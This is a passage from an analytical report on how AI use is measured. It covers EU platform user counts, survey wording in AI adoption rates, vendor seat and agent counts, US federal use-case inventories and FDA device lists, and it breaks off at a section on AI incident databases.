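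The court annulled TikTok's fee decision, and Meta's on the same day, on procedural grounds. The Commission had attached its method to the individual fee decisions, but the Act required it to set out the method in a delegated act. This is a type of secondary law on which the Commission must consult national experts and to which the European Parliament and the Council can object. The court also held that "active recipient" must have the same meaning throughout the Act, for fees as well as designations.

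Neither company got an immediate refund, because the court kept the decisions in force while the Commission fixes the defect. The Commission has up to 12 months to do so once each judgment becomes final, but it appealed in both cases, which delays the start of that period. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026) lists both appeals as pending at the end of March 2026, among eleven court cases over fees.

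The Commission does not appear to have adopted a delegated act on counting users yet (Garot, 2026). In February, Brandstätter and Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *EU deprioritizes setting out key calculation of tech company user numbers* that it had given the work lower priority. The Commission's original proposal for the DSA would have obliged it to set a method, but the final text says only that it "may" do so. By contrast, the Digital Markets Act, a separate EU law on dominant platforms, has an annex with a "specific methodology" for counting active users (Prighter).

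### When the method matters

The missing method makes little practical difference for ChatGPT. If OpenAI had counted every person three times, 159.1 million would still represent 53 million people, which is above the threshold. An independent audience survey before designation would have taken time and money without changing the result. The provider already has the logs, and the Commission can use other evidence when it doubts a figure. The Commission made its own determinations for two pornography sites. It found Pornhub above the threshold and Stripchat below it, and ended Stripchat's designation in May 2025.

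When a platform is close to the 45 million threshold, small choices in how it counts users can determine which side it falls on. Roblox, the gaming platform that the Commission designated on the same day as ChatGPT, reported 46.6 million users. If a tenth of those were duplicates, as Meta estimated for Facebook, the true figure would be 41.9 million. LinkedIn reports 45.2 million logged-in users and, separately, 132.5 million logged-out visits. The two figures can't be added because one person can make several visits, but a company that counted only logged-in users could fall below 45 million with a very slight change of method. The Zalando judgment rules out counting only logged-in users, but it leaves open other ways to lower the count, such as requiring a longer minimum visit or filtering bots more strictly.

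None of this shows that a company has chosen its method to escape designation, but it would be hard to detect if one had. The photo site Pexels, for example, states only that its average for the first half of 2026 was "below 45 million", which would be true of a service with 5 million recipients or one with 44.9 million. Pinsent Masons read the Commission's guidance as allowing providers to withhold the actual number.

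## What counts as a firm or worker that uses AI

A company that runs a chatbot can count users from its own logs, but no such record exists for businesses that use AI. Statistical offices therefore ask businesses whether they use it, and the adoption rate is the share that say yes. Crane, Green and Soto (2025), in *Measuring AI Uptake in the Workplace*, reviewed US surveys and found that rates ranged across the surveys from 5 percent to about 40 percent among firms, and from 20 to 40 percent among workers.

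### The Census Bureau changes its question

The clearest evidence on how much wording matters comes from the US Census Bureau. Its Business Trends and Outlook Survey samples about 1.2 million employers and goes to a sixth of them every two weeks. From September 2023, the Bureau asked whether, in the previous two weeks, "did this business use Artificial Intelligence (AI) in producing goods or services?" On 17 November 2025, it replaced "in producing goods or services" with "in any of its business functions". It kept the two-week period and the examples, such as machine learning and voice recognition.

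Measured AI adoption rose from 10 percent in September to 17.3 percent in the first survey with the new wording, according to Goldschlag. The Census Bureau had interviewed respondents and found that some thought the old question did not apply to them because they did not see their business as producing goods or services. Others answered no but later in the interview described using AI for hiring, accounting or project management. Ara Kharazian, an economist at the corporate-card company Ramp, quotes these findings in *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption*.

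The new question may not explain the whole seven-point rise. The Bureau missed three rounds of data collection because of a government shutdown, so about eight weeks separate the last answers to the old question from the first answers to the new one. Some firms will have started using AI in that time. But the old measure had risen by only 3.9 percentage points in the year to September, which suggests that real growth accounts for less than one of the seven points. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology V6* confirms that its methods and weights stayed the same. The Bureau also began asking more detailed AI questions the same day it introduced the new question, and these may have prompted a few more firms to say yes.

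The effect of the new wording differed greatly between industries. In *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, Allen (2026), a Federal Reserve economist, put the rise at 159 percent in manufacturing and 47 percent in professional services, which include law, accounting and engineering. In percentage points, the rise was smaller in manufacturing (7.5) than in professional services (10.6). These figures imply that the share of firms using AI went from just under 5 percent to about 12 percent in manufacturing, and from about 23 percent to 33 percent in professional services. Professional firms were nearly five times as likely as manufacturers to count as AI users under the old wording, but less than three times as likely under the new one.

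Because the effect was so uneven, no single multiplier converts old figures into new ones. So the Bureau started a new series, and the old one stops in 2025. Kharazian supported the change but spoke to a Census economist who had opposed it because the survey could no longer be used to track growth since 2023.

### The case for the narrow question

The old wording had a purpose. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2024), in *Tracking Firm Use of AI in Real Time*, explained that the survey might leave out firms that used AI incidentally or unknowingly relied on AI in other companies' software. They defended the figures, then between 3.7 and 5.4 percent, as a measure of "more direct and significant use". The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* similarly contrasts use in production with simple tasks such as drafting emails.

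In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. They found that 69 percent of firms actively used AI, but the executives used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. Nine in ten said AI had not affected employment or productivity at their firm over the previous three years. A count of firms with any AI use would therefore have been a poor guide to AI's economic effects in that period.

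The old question was about where in the business a firm used AI, which is a poor proxy for how much it used AI. A bakery that had once asked a chatbot to adjust a recipe could correctly answer yes, even though a retailer that had handed its whole recruitment process to AI could correctly answer no. Kharazian adds that a large share of American work happens in the back office, where AI is already changing people's tasks. Asking about hours of use, or the share of tasks that involve AI, would come closer to what Bonney and colleagues wanted to measure.

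The adoption rate also depends on whether firms that answer "do not know" are included in the denominator. Around the end of 2025, about 10 or 11 percent of respondents chose that answer. Bonney and colleagues kept these firms in the denominator, whereas earlier studies using a different Census survey dropped them. Dropping them would have raised an adoption rate of 18 percent to about 20 percent.

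### "Super Intelligence"

The question changed again less than a year later. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an order to replace the government's term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). Since 19 October the survey has asked whether a business used "Super Intelligence or SI (formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI)", according to Willison's *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (2026). The legal definition did not change (Inside the Suits, *The government stops saying AI*, 2026), so in principle the same firms should say yes.

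IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* (2026) reports that the share answering "do not know" rose after the change, so some respondents seem to have been less sure. The Bureau also gave new examples, including customer service agents and tools for forecasting and pricing. These could remind firms of uses they had forgotten, while the unfamiliar label could discourage others from reporting use. The published rate combines the two effects.

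The headline figure has hardly moved so far. It was 24.6 percent for the two weeks to 4 October, the last period before the new label, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, and Goldman Sachs cited a Census figure of 25.0 percent in early December. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports this as a quarter of US "establishments" and, in a heading, of American workplaces. An establishment is a single location, such as one shop in a chain, but the Census Bureau surveys whole companies, partly because large companies said they were unwilling to supply contacts for each site. A chain with 500 shops therefore counts once, and the share of workplaces that use AI could be quite different.

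### Whether Europe is ahead of the United States

Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, coordinates a survey that counts a firm as an AI user if it uses any of eight listed technologies, including speech recognition, image recognition and language generation, for any business purpose. The survey leaves out firms with fewer than ten employees. By this measure, 19.95 percent of EU firms used AI in 2025, up from 13.5 percent in 2024 (Cyprus Mail, *Cyprus firms slow to adopt AI despite steady improvement*, 2025). National rates range from 5.2 percent in Romania to 42 percent in Denmark (The Brussels Times, *One-fifth of EU businesses use AI technologies*).

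For about two years these figures made Europe look well ahead of the United States, where the Census Bureau was reporting 5 to 7 percent. Surveys of workers showed the opposite. *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026), by Alexander Bick and four co-authors, seeks to explain the contradiction. It was published by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis.

Their explanation is that the American survey asked only about use in production, while the European one asked about all uses. Among EU firms that use AI, 21 percent use it in production, fewer than use it for marketing and sales (35 percent), organising business processes (31 percent) or accounting (23 percent). If only use in production is counted, the United States leads again, with about 7 percent of firms in early 2025 against an EU average of about 4 percent. Only Austria and Sweden had higher rates than the United States. The choice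 of definition therefore reversed the ranking, which is a much more serious error for a policymaker than a somewhat inaccurate level.

The economists then estimated what rate the United States would have reported if it had asked Europe's survey question. In European countries, the share of firms using AI for any purpose is on average five times the share using it in production. The economists applied this pattern to the American 7 percent and projected a US rate of 34 percent, about the same as the Netherlands.

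Under the Census Bureau's new wording, the measured rate was 17 percent, half of what the economists had projected. By then, production use had risen to 10 percent, from which the same method predicts 45 percent, so the gap is even larger. The economists acknowledge the gap but rule out firm size as a major cause, because excluding firms with fewer than ten employees makes little difference to the US rate. They suspect that the list of technologies explains it. A manager who says no to a general question about AI may recognise "speech recognition" as something the firm does. The Census Bureau's detailed supplements also found higher rates than its single question.

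The two surveys may also have differed in what counted as production. A European accountancy firm choosing from a list of purposes can report its AI under accounting, while an American firm answering a single question could reasonably have counted preparing clients' accounts as producing a service. If many service firms did this, the American production figure already included much of the use that Europeans reported under other headings, and multiplying it by five would count that use again. Nobody has yet established how much of the gap comes from either cause.

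The US and EU figures are still hard to compare. The first US figure under the new wording was 17.3 percent, a little below the EU's 20 percent for the same year, and the US question probably still misses some use that the EU's list captures. The latest US figure, 25 percent, is higher than the EU's, but it comes from late 2026 and the EU's from 2025, so the two differ in year as well as in the question asked.

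### From 18 percent to 78 percent

Allen compared three American surveys from the end of 2025, all of them reputable, whose results ranged from 18 to 78 percent.

| What the figure describes | Who answered | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Firms that used AI in the previous two weeks | Businesses, for the Census Bureau | 18% |
| Workers who use generative AI for their job | Individuals, for the Real-Time Population Survey | 41% |
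| Labour force at firms that use large language models | Executives, for the Atlanta Fed | 54% |
| Labour force at firms that use any AI | Executives, for the Atlanta Fed | 78% |

The last figure, 78 percent, is the share of Americans who work at a firm that has adopted AI, whether or not they use AI themselves. If one team at a company with 10,000 employees uses an AI tool, all 10,000 count. Allen describes the figure as a good upper bound on how many people have access to AI at work.

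The worker figure also depends on how often someone must use AI to be counted. The 41 percent includes anyone who says they use generative AI for their job, however rarely. About 35 percent had used it at least once in the previous week, and 12 percent used it every day. The daily figure is more useful to an official who wants to know how many jobs AI has already changed substantially.

Allen attributes most of the spread to differences in units and samples. A firm-weighted rate counts each firm equally, so it mostly reflects the smallest firms, which are by far the most numerous. An employment-weighted rate weights each firm by its number of employees, so it mostly reflects large firms. The table below combines the actual distribution of US firms and jobs, taken from Allen, with assumed adoption rates close to what the Census Bureau was finding in early 2026.

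| Employees | Share of firms | Share of jobs | Assumed adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–49 | 95% | 26.6% | 17% |
| 50–99 | 2.6% | 7.6% | 25% |
| 100–249 | 1.5% | 9.7% | 32% |
| 250 or more | 0.9% | 56.2% | 37% |

Weighting each adoption rate by share of firms gives an overall rate of 17.6 percent, while weighting by share of jobs gives 30.3 percent. These results are close to real data from a Census working paper, which found that 18 percent of firms used AI, or 32 percent when weighted by employment, according to The Culled Criterion's *Census Data Show AI Spreading Inside Firms Before It Shows in Layoffs*.

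Weighting therefore explains about 13 of the 60 points between the Census Bureau's figure and the Atlanta Fed's. Even if every firm with at least 250 employees used AI, the employment-weighted rate in this example would reach only 66 percent. The Atlanta Fed's unweighted rate for its sample of about 1,000 executives is 69.4 percent. Large firms make up a far greater share of that sample than of the economy, but applying the assumed adoption rates to its mix of firm sizes gives only about 27 percent. So Allen's explanation is right about the direction of the effect but seems to overstate the role of sampling. Most of the difference must come from how the questions were asked, who was asked and who chose to answer.

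Allen discusses several possible reasons the Atlanta Fed's survey found higher AI use than the Census Bureau's. The Atlanta Fed counted a firm as using AI if it used any of seven categories of technology, including robotics and autonomous vehicles. Restricting the count to language models lowers the figure from 78 percent to 54 percent. Executives may also know more about their firm's use of AI than whoever fills in a Census form, or they may feel pressure to report AI use as a sign of efficiency. Census respondents may still think the Bureau is interested only in substantial use.

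The worker survey gives some reason to think that the Census figure is too low. If 41 percent of workers use generative AI in their jobs, at least 41 percent must work where AI is used, yet only about 32 percent work at adopting firms according to the Census data. Part of the difference arises because the Census survey covers only private employers and a two-week period. Counting only workers who had used AI in the previous week lowers the 41 percent to 35, which is still above 32. Even if the two figures were equal, practically everyone at adopting firms would have to be using AI. Presumably some firms answer no to the Census survey while their employees use AI, with or without permission.

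There is also no reliable way to convert a firm rate into a worker rate, because the ratio between them varies by industry. At the end of 2025, 70 percent of workers in the information sector used generative AI, 1.9 times the share of firms using AI. In wholesale trade, 48 percent of workers and 13 percent of firms did, a ratio of 3.7. But the two measures rank industries in almost the same order, with information at the top and hotels and restaurants at the bottom, so an official who only wants to know which industries use AI most could use either.

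### Counting firms that pay

Some companies measure AI adoption from business purchases instead of surveys. Ramp processes card payments and bills for more than 85,000 American businesses, and counts a firm as an adopter if it paid any amount for an AI product in a given month. It put adoption at 55.9 percent for September 2026, more than twice the Census figure.

Payment records don't depend on memory or on anyone's idea of what "AI" means. But they miss free tools and employees' personal accounts, as Ramp acknowledges, and they include subscriptions that nobody uses. The larger problem is that Ramp's data cover only its own customers, who "tend to be more tech-forward than typical U.S. businesses", according to its *Business Spending Report Spring 2026* (2026). The same report still states that more than half of "U.S. businesses" now pay for AI.

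Firm size does not explain the gap. Half of Ramp's small customers (which it has defined as those with fewer than 25 employees) paid for AI in September. In the Census data that Willison charted to early October, the rate was between 21 and 24 percent for every group of firms with fewer than 50 employees. Payment records also don't necessarily produce high rates. The bank JPMorganChase tracks purchases of AI too, and adoption among small businesses in its 2025 cohort reached 10 percent within six months, while the 2019 cohort took more than six years to reach that level.

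Kharazian used Ramp's figures to argue that the Census Bureau was undercounting AI use, and he was right that the old question missed a lot of it. But in December 2025 Ramp's rate was 46.6 percent, and the new Census wording closed only about 8 points of the roughly 37-point gap between the Ramp and Census rates. Most of the remaining gap probably reflects which firms bank with or buy from a company like Ramp. Ramp also sells software for managing AI spending, which gives it a commercial interest in the subject but doesn't make its payment data wrong.

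A change in Ramp's method also complicates its ranking of AI suppliers. In May 2026, Axios' *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption* reported that 34.4 percent of Ramp's customers paid Anthropic in April and 32.3 percent paid OpenAI. Using a revised method that captures more spending by large companies, Ramp's *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* puts Anthropic at 41 percent, up 2.5 points, and OpenAI at 39.5 percent, down 0.1. The article describes Anthropic as "remaining the leader", but those changes imply that OpenAI led in the previous period, by 39.6 percent to 38.5.

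In October 2026 the St. Louis Fed added 14 series from Ramp's index to FRED, a free database that economists and journalists use heavily. The accompanying post, *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026), opens with the statement that "more than half of all businesses" paid for AI in September. Few readers would take "all businesses" to mean the customers of one card company, and they have to open the notes under the graphs to learn how well those customers represent American business. The caveats in the post's text, such as the use of free tools, all suggest that the true figure is higher. The bank had published Bick's careful article on measuring adoption only four months earlier.

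### Asking managers around the world

The consulting firm McKinsey reports the highest rate. Nearly nine in ten respondents to its 2026 survey said their organisation regularly used AI in at least one business function. According to *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026), the respondents were 1,719 people in 97 countries, 36 percent of whom worked for organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue. McKinsey weighted the answers by each country's share of the world economy.

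| Source | Latest rate | What adds one to the count | Population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau | 25.0%, late 2026 | A firm that used AI in the previous two weeks | US private employers |
| Eurostat | 20.0%, 2025 | A firm that uses any of eight technologies | EU firms with 10 or more employees |
| Ramp | 55.9%, September 2026 | A firm that paid for AI that month | Ramp's US customers |
| McKinsey | Nearly 90%, May–June 2026 | A respondent whose organisation regularly uses AI | 1,719 respondents in 97 countries |

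McKinsey's survey is useful to a manager at a large company who wants to know what similar companies are doing. Most of the world's businesses are tiny, so the survey can't be used to estimate what share of them use AI. McKinsey sells advice on adopting AI, and companies that don't use AI can read a figure near 90 percent as a sign that they are falling behind. But anyone who surveyed the same sample would get a high number. Benaich, himself a technology investor, warns against averaging figures like these into a global rate.

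### What people concluded from the figures

According to the St. Louis Fed, several early papers took the low Census rates as evidence that AI was spreading slowly among firms. They then asked why workers had adopted it so much faster than their employers, and what this meant for productivity. The old Census question certainly exaggerated this disconnect, but Bick and his co-authors go a little too far in calling it "mostly illusory", because under the new wording still only 17 percent of firms reported using AI, when about 40 percent of workers did.

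In September 2025 Apollo Global Management, an investment firm, published a chart of the Census data under the title "AI Adoption Rate Trending Down for Large Companies". It showed that the rate for firms with at least 250 employees had fallen from about 14 percent to 12 percent. Under the broader question, about 30 percent of such firms reported using AI by February 2026, and about 41 percent by October. Both of these figures come from the new series, so the change in wording can't explain the rise between them. The earlier dip could have been noise, or a real pause in the use of AI for production.

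Even using the broader figures instead of those from the old wording, Goldschlag judged diffusion to be "quite low" in many sectors, since more than six in ten firms even in the information sector were not using AI. He noted that electricity took 20 years to go from 9 to 53 percent of manufacturing horsepower, and that 12 percent of US manufacturing establishments had robots 60 years after the first one. These comparisons use different units, and the unit affects how fast AI seems to spread. Goldschlag's figures for computers count workers, with 25 percent of employed adults using one at work in 1984 and 50 percent in 1997. By that measure generative AI has spread very quickly, reaching 41 percent of workers three years after ChatGPT's launch.

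Most of these conclusions came from researchers and investors and are hard to connect to any particular government decision. The link is direct in the EU, where adoption is itself a policy target. The EU's Digital Decade programme, adopted in 2022, aims for at least 75 percent of firms to be using cloud computing, big data or AI by 2030, and Eurostat's survey supplies the figures for AI. A firm that uses only cloud computing counts towards the target, so comparing the 75 percent with the 20 percent of firms that use AI makes Europe look further behind than it is.

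Eurostat's definition also affects which policies appear to work. A firm counts as an AI user once it uses one of the eight technologies, and heavier use doesn't change the count. A government that gave a transcription tool to every firm with ten or more employees would raise its national rate far more than one that helped a few hundred manufacturers redesign their factories around AI. Helping a business with nine employees would not affect the rate.

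## What counts as a deployment

Adoption rates show how many firms use AI, but are a poor measure of how much AI those firms use. Companies and governments try to measure this by counting deployments, for which they use several units.

Imagine a hospital that buys 1,000 licences for an AI assistant. In one month, 600 employees use it, and each gets 50 replies of 500 tokens (the chunks of text that a language model reads and writes). Employees have also built 200 agents (programs in which a model takes actions such as booking appointments), but only 15 run that month. The hospital uses AI for three purposes in all.

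| Unit | What adds one | Hospital's count | What the unit leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business customer | An organisation with an account or contract | 1 | The organisation's size |
| Licensed seat | A licence for one employee | 1,000 | Whether the employee uses it |
| Seat in use | A licence used at least once that month | 600 | How often, and for what |
| Agent created | An agent that someone has built or registered | 200 | Whether it runs |
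| Agent running | An agent that did something that month | 15 | Whether the work was useful |
| Use case | A purpose for which the hospital uses AI | 3 | How many people it affects |
| Token | A chunk of text in a reply | 15 million | How many people and tasks it served |

### Customers and seats

Microsoft (2026) told investors in July that it had more than 30 million paid seats for Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in its office software. Microsoft 365 for IT Pros' *Azure Tops $100 Billion As Microsoft Reports FY26 Q4 Results* (2026) estimated that this was about 6.5 percent of all paid Microsoft 365 seats. By October, the total number of paid Microsoft 365 seats had reached 470 million, according to Redmond's *Microsoft Cloud Powers FY27 Q1 Results* (2026).

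The seat count includes employees who never open Copilot. It also misses some people who use it, because it excludes consumer subscriptions and office subscribers who use Copilot Chat, as Foley explained in *Microsoft Claims 15 Million Paid M365 Copilot Seats* (2026). Reporters sometimes treat seats as users. MediaPost's *Microsoft Cloud Services Surpass $100B* (2026) reported that Copilot "grew 20 million paid users last quarter", but the number of seats had grown by 10 million.

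Counting customers obscures the scale of use even more. Microsoft has 100,000 customers for Foundry, its platform for building AI applications, and a start-up adds as much to that total as a multinational. NHS England counts as one Copilot customer, but it is rolling the product out to 505,000 clinicians and staff, equal to about a sixtieth of all paid seats.

Microsoft defines "high usage" of Copilot seats as more than 80 percent of a customer's users being active in a month. The threshold and period are clear, although someone who opens Copilot once a month can count as active. The company reported that customers now reach this level within days, but not how many have reached it. According to Millward's *Microsoft Q1 Earnings* (2026), it gave no new user numbers for Copilot in October and instead reported that daily users had grown more than fivefold in a year. The number of users can't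 be worked out from that growth alone, since a rise from 1 million to 5 million and a rise from 4 million to 20 million are both fivefold.

Seats in use, combined with the price, are the best of these units for a government deciding whether to buy or renew licences. If the imaginary hospital pays Copilot's list price of $30 a month for each seat, it spends $50 a month for each employee who actually uses the assistant. Evidence of benefit matters too. Microsoft said a trial at NHS England had saved employees an average of 43 minutes a day, which would be more useful to another health service than any seat total, provided the trial measured the time well.

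Vendors can fairly reply that they publish what investors and customers ask for. Foley said many people had been curious about the seat count. It also helps investors estimate revenue. At list price, 30 million seats would bring in $10.8 billion a year. But investors also need to know what customers actually pay, because many pay 20 to 40 percent less than list, according to Directions on Microsoft (2026). If every customer got a 40 percent discount, the total would be about $6.5 billion.

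The defence is weaker when a seat count is treated as a measure of use. Law's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Passes 30 Million Paid Seats* (2026) presented the July results as the clearest answer so far to whether people were paying for Copilot and "actually using it", but paid seats show only that customers are paying. Customers are also starting to ask for evidence of value. In November Microsoft announced a tool that compares a company's AI spending with the time saved and the estimated financial value. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said the reason was that businesses need to see what they get for their money.

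### Agents registered and agents at work

Agent 365, Microsoft's system for managing companies' AI agents, had nearly 40 million registered agents in July and more than 50 million in October. These totals show only how fast companies are registering agents, but Duprey (2026), in *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella Just Revealed 50 Million AI Agents*, wrote that the October figure "shows how fast companies are putting AI to work". The July total came from "tens of thousands of companies", which implies an average of at least roughly 400 agents per company, and Microsoft 365 for IT Pros asked how many were doing useful work rather than being experiments.

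Activity data help a little in judging how many registered agents are in use. By October, customers had used Microsoft's compliance software to audit 7.6 billion agent activities, an average of about 150 per registered agent. But the total would be the same if one million agents had performed 7,600 activities each and the other 49 million had never run. The research firm Gartner forecasts that companies will cancel more than 40 percent of agent projects by the end of 2027. If they leave the abandoned agents in the registry, the count could keep rising while use falls.

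The registered total remains useful to a company's security team, since an agent that nobody uses may still have access to email or payroll. A regulator would need a narrower count, such as the number of running agents that can make payments or change official records without a person's approval.

### Tokens and energy

Token counts measure how much text models process, so they rise when replies get longer. Many current models also reason at length before they answer, which uses more tokens. Suppose a company's staff ask a million questions a month and the average reply grows from 500 tokens to 10,000. The monthly volume rises twentyfold, from 500 million tokens to 10 billion, even though the number of users and tasks stays the same.

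The same change affects counts of heavy users. Microsoft reported that the number of Foundry customers processing tokens at a rate of a trillion a year had quadrupled. That is about 2.7 billion tokens a day. If we count only the tokens in replies, a customer would need about 5.5 million replies a day to reach that rate at 500 tokens each, but only about 270,000 at 10,000 tokens each. So a customer could join the group by switching to a model that reasons for longer.

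Agents also add tokens because they often reread their earlier work at every step. In a ten-step task where each step adds 1,000 tokens, a model that rereads everything up to that point processes 55,000 tokens to work through 10,000 tokens of text. Nadella has said he doesn't want customers "token-maxxing", which Millward explains as using as many tokens as possible even when this hurts performance.

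Tokens are a reasonable unit for a company that sells computing by the token. Allen also argues that the price and quantity of tokens used help show whether investment in AI infrastructure is sustainable, and calls for more research on the subject. An energy ministry might find tokens more useful than seats, since each token takes some electricity to produce. But the amount varies with the model and the hardware, and it changes quickly. Microsoft said it had quadrupled the throughput of its Copilot workloads since the start of the year. If token volume rose twentyfold while the same machines processed four times as many tokens per hour, machine time would rise only fivefold.

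Ministries planning power supplies should therefore ask for metered electricity use at data centres. Microsoft's most relevant figure for them is the gigawatt of data-centre capacity it added in one quarter, but this is a maximum load and includes computing other than AI.

### How much code AI writes

In July, Microsoft said that "one in three pull requests on GitHub now involves an agent". GitHub is its site for storing and sharing code, and a pull request is a proposal to change a project. The figure is a share of proposals, some of which the project's maintainers will reject, and "involves" could cover an agent that only reviewed what a person wrote. Readers could easily misread it as meaning that agents write a third of all code.

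A hypothetical team shows how much measured AI use depends on the unit counted. In one week, its programmers type 30,000 characters of code and accept another 90,000 that an AI tool suggests. They delete 60,000 of the accepted characters before merging the rest into the product, so half of the merged code comes from the tool. The team merges ten changes. Only two contain the tool's code, but an AI agent reviews all ten.

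| What the team counts | AI's share |
|---|---|
| Accepted characters, out of those accepted or typed | 75% |
| Merged lines, if all lines are equally long | 50% |
| Whole changes that contain AI-written code | 20% |
| Whole changes that involve an agent in any way | 100% |

Counting accepted characters helps the tool's designers see whether programmers want its suggestions. Counting merged lines comes closer to measuring what ends up in the product, but a tool that writes long-winded code raises its own share. None of the four percentages measures how much labour the team saved, because the team may have spent hours checking and deleting code.

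The most useful count for a regulator of, say, banking software would be the number of whole changes that AI wrote and that went into service without human review. In the example, that number could be zero, one or two.

### The US inventory of AI use cases

Federal agencies must list their AI use cases every year. *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), from the White House's Office of Management and Budget, defines a use case as a "specific scenario in which AI is designed, developed, procured, or used" for an agency's work. Agencies must therefore list systems they are still developing or buying, as well as pilots. The category for systems in operation includes those an agency is "actively" authorising, so a system may count as in operation before anyone uses it. Retired systems stay on the list for one more year, and agencies in doubt should "err on the side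 of inclusion".

The rules for common commercial products, by contrast, lower the count. OMB names 20 everyday uses, such as drafting documents, summarising reports and generating code. Unless a use is high-impact, an agency can report it once on a separate list, however many offices have it. An agency can therefore give 50,000 employees a chatbot for drafting without adding to the main total, even though a project that is only planned adds one. The inventory also excludes the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies and most basic and applied research.

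| Inventory | Use cases |
|---|---|
| Fiscal year 2022 | About 1,200 |
| 2023 | 710 |
| 2024, first version (December 2024) | 1,757 |
| 2024, updated version (January 2025) | 2,133 |
| 2025 | 3,611 |

The first total comes from *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), an audit by Congress's Government Accountability Office (GAO), and the next two are in Werner's *Federal Agencies Double AI Use Cases in 2024* (2024). OMB's *2024 Federal Agency AI Use Case Inventory* has the updated total. The growth rate for 2025 depends on which 2024 total is the baseline. GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) used the original 2024 total and reported an increase of 105 percent. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* used the updated total, which is the better baseline because it includes more of the agencies' submissions.

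Even the 70 percent figure overstates new activity. NASA went from 18 use cases to 425, and its spokeswoman told FedScoop that this was because the agency had started reporting research and development projects. Without NASA, the government's total rose by 51 percent. The health department, which GovExec credited with driving the growth, added 176 use cases, fewer than half as many as NASA.

GovExec also called the health department's 447 entries "active", though the inventory includes planned and retired systems. Of the 3,611 entries in the full federal inventory, 1,818 were in operation or on trial, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026). Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) found that nearly 60 percent of the entries with a known stage were pilots or earlier. FedScoop reported that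 about 9 percent of all entries were for retired systems. These shares suggest that only about three in ten were in full operation.

Auditors have found errors as well as broad definitions. In the 2022 inventories, GAO found incomplete or inaccurate data at 15 of 20 agencies, two of which had listed systems they later decided were not AI. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) examined the IRS, whose internal inventory had 126 "active" use cases in June 2025. The IRS was still developing 77 of them, and 65 of the 126 were too sensitive for the public list or exempt from it as research. The IRS had also left out several AI tools it had contracted for to help build criminal cases, which are surely among the uses an overseer would most want to see. The Small Business Administration published nothing from 2021 to 2024 and then listed seven use cases, none of them close to full implementation,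 according to MeriTalk's *SBA Falls Short on Mandated AI Disclosure, GAO Warns*.

### What officials did with the totals

Discussing the increase in reported use cases, OMB's deputy director for management, Eric Ueland, said that more than three quarters of the largest agencies had deployed a major chatbot "to at least 10,000 employees", according to FedScoop. His figure is more informative than the total number of use cases because it includes a threshold, but it reflects how many employees can open a chatbot, not how many do. GAO's *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025) also used the inventory to show growth. It found that use cases at 11 agencies had nearly doubled in a year, from 571 to 1,110, though it described them as "reported" use cases.

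In both cases, officials used the count as evidence of uptake, but neither case shows that a miscount led to a bad decision. The direction of the trend is probably right. Valerie Wirtschafter, who analysed the inventory for Brookings, told FedScoop that the rise was probably due to better reporting and new uses, "and also NASA". It is hard to tell how much each contributed, partly because some agencies don't give their use cases permanent identifiers. Brookings could match just over 1,000 entries between 2024 and 2025 by agency and name, and some of the unmatched entries may be old systems with new names.

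The inventory is more useful for oversight than for measuring growth, because it lets outsiders see what an agency uses AI for and which uses are risky. But the definition of risk changed too. The Biden administration's category covered AI that would "control or significantly influence" certain outcomes, while the Trump administration's "high-impact" category requires AI to be the "principal basis" for them. In 2025, agencies labelled 445 use cases high-impact and put another 110 in a new category for uses they had presumed to be high-impact but decided were not. Counting those would raise the high-impact total by 25 percent. Brookings found 32 use cases that had lost their risk label since 2024, including some that help FBI field offices sort through threats.

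Procurement officials need different information from the same agencies. The *DOE AI Use Case Inventory* includes a separate spreadsheet of common commercial uses with estimated numbers of licences. If the Department of Energy added how many of those licences employees used each month, officials could see where it was paying for unused ones.

### Authorised medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration's list of AI-enabled medical devices passed 1,200 entries in 2025. Each entry is an authorisation to market a product. A company that substantially changes its software may need a new authorisation, so one product can appear several times. A device can also stay on the list even if no hospital ever buys it. Suppose one company has three authorised versions of a scan-reading program that 900 hospitals use, and five other companies each have one device that nobody uses. The list would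 show eight entries, although only one product is in clinical use.

The FDA compiles its list of AI-enabled medical devices mainly by searching the public summaries of its decisions for AI-related terms, and it warns that the list is not comprehensive. Much of the AI used in hospitals is also outside the agency's authority. Software that only writes up a doctor's notes is generally not a medical device, so the list excludes it however many patients it affects. Microsoft says its healthcare products automated 28 million patient encounters in one quarter.

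The number of authorisations is a good measure of the FDA's workload and could help it decide how many reviewers to hire. To decide which devices to monitor for harm, the agency would need to know how many hospitals use each one and on how many patients.

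## What counts as an AI incident

Officials who want to know how often AI systems do harm usually turn to incident databases. The best known are the AI Incident Database (AIID), the AIAAIC Repository, and the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. Lawmakers in the EU, California and New York have also written definitions that determine what companies must report. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compared these definitions and found a basic disagreement over whether an event that could have caused harm, but didn't, is an incident.

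### Three public databases

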